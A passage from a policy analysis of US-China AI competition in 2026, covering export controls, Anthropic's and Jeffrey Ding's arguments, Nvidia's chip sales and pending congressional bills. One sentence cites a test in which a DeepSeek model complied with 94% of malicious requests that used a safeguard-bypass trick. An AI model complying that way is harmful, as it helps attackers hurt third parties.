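| Cloud computing | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Phones, computers, drones and industrial robots | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

China's factories help AI most directly by making power equipment. Ma reports that in March 2026 China exported 68 GW of solar panels, more than Spain had installed in total. China can use the same production lines to supply its own data centres.

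Chinese companies also build data centre modules in factories, then ship them to the site and join them together. This can deliver a data centre in Ulanqab in 100 days and cut the cost by more than 10%, according to Caixin Global. The method needs fewer skilled workers on site, the kind Amazon is struggling to find in Texas. It lets companies use chips sooner after receiving them, but it doesn't increase the number of chips.

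China's control over some raw materials could slow the construction of American data centres. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, an ingredient in the fibre-optic cables that connect AI chips, and restricted its export in 2023. Goujon and colleagues warn that a shortage could delay data centres even when their owners have enough chips and power.

#### Robots and factory AI

Robots suit China's strengths better than data centres do. A robot needs motors, magnets, batteries, sensors and a body, and China makes most of these in large numbers. When an engineer in one of its coastal electronics cities changes a design, suppliers nearby can quickly make the new part. Goujon and colleagues think this gives Chinese companies an advantage in new kinds of robots. It could also leave American robot makers dependent on Chinese components.

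Many of the chips in a robot are older types that manage power or read sensors, and Chinese factories are getting better at making those. A robot or factory camera can also run a small open-weight model adapted to one job, such as spotting faulty parts. The Chinese government wants AI applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, though the target is too vague to check.

Using AI widely in factories could make China richer and give its developers more data, even if the best models remained American. But developers still have to train the models, and larger ones have to run in data centres. If Chinese factories adopt AI as quickly as Beijing hopes, they will need more inference chips, which are already scarce. Robot makers also need foreign customers to justify production on this scale, and Goujon and colleagues expect foreign sales to depend partly on whether the United States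 and its partners restrict Chinese connected devices.

#### Why advanced chips are different

Solar panels and AI chips both start as slices of silicon, but solar cells tolerate small defects far better. A solar manufacturer can expand by adding production lines. SMIC gains less from adding lines because its older machines need extra steps and produce more defective chips.

Companies in the United States and its partner countries control the supply of the most advanced chipmaking machines and of key materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. According to Goujon and colleagues, TSMC alone has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as Huawei and SMIC have for their best ones. They expect China's production of AI chips to rise substantially over the next few years, and because China has surplus electricity, a lack of power is unlikely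 to delay the use of those chips.

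## Should the United States tighten controls, sell more chips or compete in other ways?

By early December 2026, Congress was close to tightening the controls. Selling more chips to China had become difficult whatever Washington decided, because Beijing let American chips in only when it suited Chinese plans. Expanding the electricity supply and spreading the use of AI faster at home would help the United States under either policy, but these steps would not determine which chips China gets.

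Most people in the debate want some mixture of these policies. They disagree mainly about how soon AI will change the balance of power between countries, and about whether chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, makes a detailed case for tighter controls in its paper *2028* (2026). It published the paper on 14 May, the day before China reportedly blocked the RTX 5090D V2, so it is not a response to the ban.

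Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armed forces by 2028. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such systems for hacking, for war and for automated repression that no longer needed large numbers of police and censors. The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Computing power is the most important ingredient of AI, and American and allied companies produce far more of it than Chinese ones.
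2. The advantage compounds. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and it increasingly uses its own models to build the next ones.
3. Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.
4. If Washington closed those routes, it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic therefore wants more money for enforcement, limits on Chinese use of foreign data centres and stricter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale covert distillation is illegal, and it wants the government to promote American AI abroad.

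The best evidence for this case comes from Chinese companies. Executives at leading Chinese labs say a shortage of computing power is a main obstacle and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted US chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. Smuggling is also substantial. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

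The figure of 12 to 24 months is much less well supported, since Anthropic gives no calculation for it. The top score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14 points a year, so a lead that long would mean a gap of 14 to 28 points. The gap at the end of 2025 was 8.7 points. Two months after the paper came out, Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap instead. But Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia chips abroad in July, so K3 does not show what would happen if they couldn't. Moonshot has warned that the November 2026 rule could slow its releases, which is early evidence that closing that route would lengthen the lead.

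Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because labs in a close race would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This result is a reason to worry about Chinese models, but it doesn't show that American labs would slow down if they were further ahead, since they also compete with one another.

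Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, some of which were allegedly trained on answers from Anthropic's models. Fewer chips for Chinese developers and a law against distillation would both help its business.

### Two years or ten?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI. Ding mainly objects to the idea that the next two years will decide the contest. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the company's new paper put it in 2028.

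Even if the technology arrives on time, Ding expects companies and armies to take much longer to use it. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

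The disagreement over timing matters because the drawbacks of export controls appear later. The controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to organise themselves so that later US controls have less effect. Suppose, with invented dates, that China would have enough advanced chips of its own by 2040 without controls and by 2035 with them. The controls would reduce China's computing power until 2035. From 2035 to 2040, Washington would face an independent Chinese industry that might otherwise still have relied on imports. If AI changes the balance of power in 2028, the controls will have helped the United States during the decisive period. If the change comes in the late 2030s, Washington may have lost its influence because of the controls shortly before needing it.

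Ding's history is good evidence about whole economies and armies, but some uses of AI don't require reorganisation on that scale. A small government team could almost immediately use a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox example is a case of defence, but it still shows a powerful model having practical effects within weeks. A reader commenting on Ding's article also objected that it barely considers the possibility that AI will improve very rapidly as AI systems help build better ones.

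The case for tightening controls is strongest for hacking and similar uses, where a lead of a few months could matter. The claim that the country with the best model in 2028 will set the rules for the world is a weaker reason to tighten them. Ding notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the rate of American businesses, which suggests that China might be slow to benefit even from models as good as America's.

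Ding also thinks that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, particularly if the two countries wanted to verify an agreement through features built into chips. Anthropic, by contrast, expects Beijing to be more willing to negotiate if the United States were far ahead. Neither offers much evidence. Ding has written a book about the slower timetable and so has a professional stake in it, though a smaller one than Anthropic's.

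### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia and some administration officials argue that China will build AI anyway, so the United States is better off if China builds it on American chips. Developers who write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, find it expensive to switch to other chips. Each sale should make the next one more likely and deprive Huawei of customers and the money to improve its chips. In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

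Jensen Huang has made the argument for years. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He resigned on 12 November but returned before the end of the month. In written evidence to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he still argued that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, and added that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

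Nvidia would profit from the sales, and the US government would collect its 25% tariff.

Chinese labs depend on Nvidia, especially for training. They kept using its CUDA software on rented chips, older chips and gaming cards through four years in which Washington barred the best chips. This is good evidence that Nvidia's software is hard to leave, but not that Washington must sell China more chips to keep the labs using it.

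Dependence is also difficult to use as leverage. Washington gains influence from it only by threatening to stop sales, and buyers look for another supplier once they believe the threat. The 2022 controls and the 2025 H20 licence requirement both exploited China's reliance on Nvidia, and Chinese companies bought few H20s after Washington allowed sales again.

#### Semafor's conference finding

The dependence argument had "virtually no support" among the speakers at Semafor's April conference in Washington, according to Semafor's (2026) newsletter of 12 May, three days before the reported ban.

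*Semafor launches Semafor Intelligence, a new AI-enabled editorial insight product* (Keidan, 2026) describes how an AI tool went through everything speakers had said on stage and extracted 4,900 separate claims by more than 300 people. The tool recorded each claim's topic, the speaker's position and the supporting evidence, then ranked themes by the weight of opinion behind them. Semafor's editors examined the strongest patterns and wrote up nine themes, with links to the transcripts.

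That comes to about 16 claims per speaker on subjects as varied as the Iran war and private lending, so perhaps only a few speakers discussed chip sales to China. Neither the newsletter nor Keidan's article gives the number who did. An argument could have virtually no support because a hundred speakers rejected it, or because only three mentioned it and none agreed.

Semafor had invited chief executives, ministers, central bankers and lawmakers, so the speakers were not a cross-section of experts either. Both accounts quote an Anthropic co-founder in favour of controls, whom Keidan identifies as Jack Clark. Clark called people who think chip sales carry no disadvantage "horribly wrong". The finding shows that few people publicly defended the dependence argument at a large business conference, which is notable because many of those present would normally favour trade. However, it provides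 little evidence about whether the argument is correct.

#### What the May 2026 ban changes

China can become dependent on American chips only if it keeps buying them. US conditions on testing and remote users might explain why Beijing blocked the H200 in January. But China reportedly also blocked the RTX 5090D V2, which carried no such conditions, so better terms from Washington might not be enough to secure a lasting market. American officials have also said openly that they want China to rely on American technology, which gives a government that fears dependence another reason to refuse.

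However, Beijing's refusal softened after May. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That is about half its H20 sales to China in the quarter when Washington stopped them. If all the chips were H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 80,000, with about 9% of the total computing power that Epoch AI expected from Huawei's 2026 output.

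On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had announced its restrictions on foreign data centres the day before, and Technopolis News reports that Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls on 17 November. Pressure from Washington is at least as likely an explanation for the halt as a new Chinese refusal.

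These sales, and the huge orders for the RTX Pro 5500, suggest that Beijing will allow American chips in when Chinese companies are short of computing power. Nvidia can earn a lot from selling to China, but China can stop buying once Huawei makes enough chips. Until then, the sales relieve the shortage that the controls are meant to create. Revenue is therefore a much stronger reason to sell than lasting influence.

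### Controls on chipmaking equipment

A Chinese ban on Nvidia's chips does not affect US controls on chipmaking equipment, because China still wants the machines. China's Commerce Ministry attacked the MATCH Act before the Beijing summit and objected again in July, when members of Congress moved to add that bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

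Chip controls reduce the computing power China can buy now, but they also send customers to Huawei. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can supply to those customers, but they take longer to work because factories can keep using the machines they already own. Restrictions on servicing work faster because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

Both sides of the argument over chip sales have reason to support equipment controls. If chip controls encourage China to build its own industry, equipment controls can slow that effort and reduce the long-run harm that worries Ding. And if Washington wants China to depend on Nvidia, it has to stop China from making chips just as good. It is therefore consistent to sell chips while restricting the machines that make them, but selling the machines too would undermine that policy. EconoTimes reported on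 2 December that Amodei opposes selling either.

The main weakness of equipment controls is that Washington cannot enforce them effectively alone. After the 2022 rules, some Chinese buyers switched from Korean to Dutch machines. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so if the Dutch government joined tighter controls, it would be asking an important national company to accept a large loss of revenue. Chinese toolmakers are also gaining share in their home market, although they remain far behind in advanced lithography.

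### Competing in other ways

Some analysts and politicians think Washington pays too much attention to chips. Goujon and colleagues argued in August 2026 that policy had "fixated" on chips, cloud computing and models, and that a durable strategy also needed industrial capacity. According to the newsletter article *Weekly*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the related point in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks).

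If that is China's aim, the United States will need more than a better model to stay ahead. Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton, warned at Semafor's conference that China's use of AI to upgrade its factories might prove more durable than the American pursuit of superintelligence, Keidan reports. Republican senator Steve Daines told Semafor after visiting China that the United States must compete with the country rather than decouple from it.

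More electricity would help soonest, because Amazon already owns chips that it cannot yet power. Washington could pursue this without Beijing's consent or an ally's cooperation. Former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson told the same conference that utilities could not meet the demand.

Releasing American open-weight models is a harder choice. American businesses have adopted Chinese ones largely because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and good American alternatives could win some of those users back. Huang told the Senate that open models help researchers examine AI and make it safer. But Chinese developers could also download the American models, and Anthropic warns that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips for both open and closed ones.

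American companies also need foreign customers to trust them to deliver. Since January 2025 the US government has issued and withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, then restricted chips for data centres with large Chinese customers. A Malaysian company planning a data centre for the next ten years might reasonably wonder whether a Chinese supplier would be more predictable.

The administration has tried to reassure such buyers with Pax Silica (a pact on technology supply chains) and a programme to promote American AI exports. In *US push to create AI, tech supply chains faces big hurdles*, Dress (2026) expected both to struggle with a fractured world trading system and political divisions at home. Steadier rules would also sometimes conflict with tighter ones. Washington imposed the November rule on short notice because Chinese labs were using data centres in friendly countries, and a promise not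 to change the rules would have left that route open.

The strongest objection to relying on these measures is that they do nothing to stop a Chinese lab or the Chinese military from using American chips during the years it takes to build power lines and factories. The measures can strengthen the US position, but Washington still has to decide whether to license exports of the next chip like the H200.

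### The bills before Congress

In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to add three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their terms as they stood on 4 December:

| Bill | Main terms | Likely effect |
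|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Targets Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. | Stops the administration from approving Blackwell sales and makes H200 licences less certain |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. | Makes smuggling easier to detect |
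| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Gives partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. | Slows the growth of Chinese chip production |

The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Nvidia's B200. But the administration can drop that presumption without asking Congress, as it did for the H200. A law would stop it from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal. Companies could still sell the H200 with a licence, but each sale would depend on Congress as well as the administration and the Chinese government.

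Tracking could help with smuggling, a problem Nvidia has now acknowledged. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require foreign neoclouds to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Tracking could also make American chips less acceptable in China, whose internet regulator had already asked whether they contained hidden access points.

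The MATCH Act became milder during negotiations. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but now they would need US permission. None of the three bills deals mainly with distillation. A separate bill on that subject had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously by May, according to Anthropic.

#### How the bills gained support

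Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's draft of the defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

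In September Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia had lobbied against an earlier Banks bill in 2025 with support from the White House. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should pass the defence bill without provisions that would harm the American AI chip industry.

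The Megaspeed scandal made that position harder to defend. On 10 November, Reuters reported that the allegations would probably help the bills (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one congressional leaders needed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills.

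Scott then opened a televised hearing with Huang by saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the 2025 bill and asked whether he now favoured it. In his written statement, Huang said that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply, but he did not say which bills he supported.

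The bills were not yet law on 5 December. Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and President Trump sign it.

### The administration's position

The Trump administration has followed parts of all three approaches. It has licensed some H200 sales, tightened the rules on foreign data centres and promoted American AI abroad. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies, but that documents also show the administration approving very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

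Trump has kept his support for Huang separate from the new restrictions. Huang told senators that the president had called him twice during his absence from Nvidia. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on social media during the hearing that the federal investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important.

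In that post, which was about the investigation, Trump did not commit to signing or opposing the chip bills. If they stay in the defence bill, he can reject them only by vetoing the whole package. On 17 December, senators plan to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licences. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.
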